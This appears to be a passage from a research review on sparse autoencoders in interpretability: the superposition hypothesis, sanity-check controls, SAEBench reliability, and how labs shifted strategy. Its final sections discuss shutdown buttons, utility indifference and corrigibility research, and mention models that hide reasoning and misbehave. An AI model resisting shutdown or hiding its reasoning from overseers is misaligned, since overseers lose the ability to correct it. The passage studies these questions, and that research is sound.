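
The working definition that researchers used most comes from the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction, and that only a few are active at once. With two numbers, for example, a network could store three features as directions at 120 degrees to one another:

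A = (1, 0), B = (−½, √3/2), C = (−½, −√3/2).

The activity (−1, √3) is then 2B. It also equals A + 3B + C, because A + B + C = 0. If we assume that features are rarely active, we have a reason to prefer 2B, which uses one feature rather than three.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that searches for such directions. It rewrites each list of numbers x as a weighted sum of directions from a large dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

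(squared error in rebuilding x) + λ × (sum of the weights).

The number λ sets how strongly training favours small weights, most of which end up at zero. In practice, researchers came to call any direction this procedure found a feature. They knew they had no list of a model's true features to compare these directions with.

The definition made a great deal of research possible without requiring researchers to agree on what a feature really is. In 2023, they found directions in small models that responded to DNA sequences or legal language. By 2024, they had applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. They could also try to edit the facts a model had learned. In one standard test, they change the directions that are active for "Paris" so that the model places the city in Japan, then check that it still gives French as the language spoken there.

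### Controls that the definition failed

By 2025 the evidence against sparse autoencoders was growing. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, which would be surprising if the features belonged to the model. Other researchers found that simpler methods often did better on practical tasks.

Korznikov and colleagues then tested the definition on artificial data, using lists of 100 numbers generated from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each autoencoder a dictionary of 3,200 directions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, mainly those of the most common features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered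 43 per cent. When all the features were equally common, TopK found nearly all of them, but another design found only 3 of the 3,200. So assuming that features are rarely active can lead an autoencoder to the right directions, but a good reconstruction does not show that it found them.

For a real model, nobody knows the true directions, so the researchers used a control. They trained ordinary autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which important parts stayed at or near their random starting values. These were the main results:

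| Test (higher is better) | Fully trained | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well a description of a feature predicts when it is active | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The control is only partly random, because the directions behind the 0.79 score could turn by up to 37 degrees during training. A direction that starts at right angles to a true feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, where 1 would be a perfect match. With completely frozen directions, one design still equalled its trained version at detecting concepts, with 0.70 each. But the score for rebuilding activity fell to 0.58 in another design, and the score for editing facts fell to about 0.6. Training the directions therefore improves scores on two of the tests.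 Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders, amounts to a provisional definition of a good one. Chanin ran its tests repeatedly on the same autoencoder, followed the scores during training, and checked some of them against artificial data. One test removes the directions most closely tied to a concept and checks whether a program that detects that concept loses more accuracy than programs that detect related concepts. With one common setting, two single scores had to differ by 0.083 before the difference meant much, and the average score was only 0.094. When this test removed 500 directions, and also in a test of removing bias, autoencoders scored worse the longer they trained, which taken literally would mean that an untrained autoencoder was better than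 a trained one.

Researchers mostly use such tests to choose between similar designs, and the tests did this poorly. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each. Only seven of 34 measures distinguished the variants from each other clearly better than chance, and four of those seven only measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt the model's activity. The most reliable of the other tests used 113 datasets, while its original version used five.

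### How laboratories responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team changed its strategy during 2025, after publishing disappointing results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to choosing specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda recommended proxy tasks that researchers can test on current models. A proxy task can be as misleading as a faulty benchmark, but researchers can more easily notice that a method has failed to solve a problem than that it has found the wrong features.

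Anthropic's team made a similar change. For years it had aimed to break models down into understandable components, but it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Another is the need to investigate why models have misbehaved. These reasons concern urgent uses for the research, so the change is only indirect evidence that the old definition had failed.

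The team can also read concepts from a model without a dictionary of sparse directions, using its Jacobian lens. The lens estimates how small changes in a layer's activity affect the rest of the network, averaged over many positions in a text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions add a lot of noise. They grouped similar activity together and gave little weight to the groups that produced poor readings. Their version more reliably showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, which researchers can check when they know what steps a problem requires.

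### Feedback and lock-in

Researchers found the faults of utility indifference by proof sooner than they found those of sparse autoencoders by experiment. Soares and colleagues published their counterexamples, which required only a coin and some imaginary machinery, together with the definition. Korznikov and colleagues published their control more than two years after the early successes with language models, although it was simple to build and each autoencoder took about 12 hours to train on one processor. People had little reason to look for such a control earlier because the autoencoders scored highly.

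Proofs about utility indifference could not show how a trained model would respond to a shutdown request. Experiments on Thornley's definition have begun to show this, with the unwelcome finding that the order of the options affected the answers. Experiments also helped researchers separate the question of whether a method for finding features is useful from the question of whether it finds the features the model uses. A sparse autoencoder can help someone investigate a model even if another training run would give different features.

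Lock-in looks much weaker for sparse autoencoders than for OAE1, even though they had most of what it requires, including shared software, published dictionaries and a standard benchmark. Chanin warns that researchers build on whichever variant scores best, so errors in the tests can spread through later work. But some of the strongest criticism came from people with a stake in the method. Chanin co-wrote the SAEBench paper, and Korznikov and several colleagues had designed a sparse autoencoder of their own in 2025. Two leading laboratories also changed direction within about three years of the first successes.

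The shutdown button became entrenched to some extent, though utility indifference never did. Soares and colleagues introduced the button as a small model of corrigibility, and by 2024 Thornley was treating shutdown as a problem in its own right. This focus is partly sensible, since AI systems that reliably shut down would benefit people even if the systems had other faults. It also arose because shutdown is easy to formalise. A theorist can represent the button being pressed as a single variable, whereas most of the definitions of manipulation that Byrnes reviewed either count honest advice as manipulation or fail to count brainwashing.
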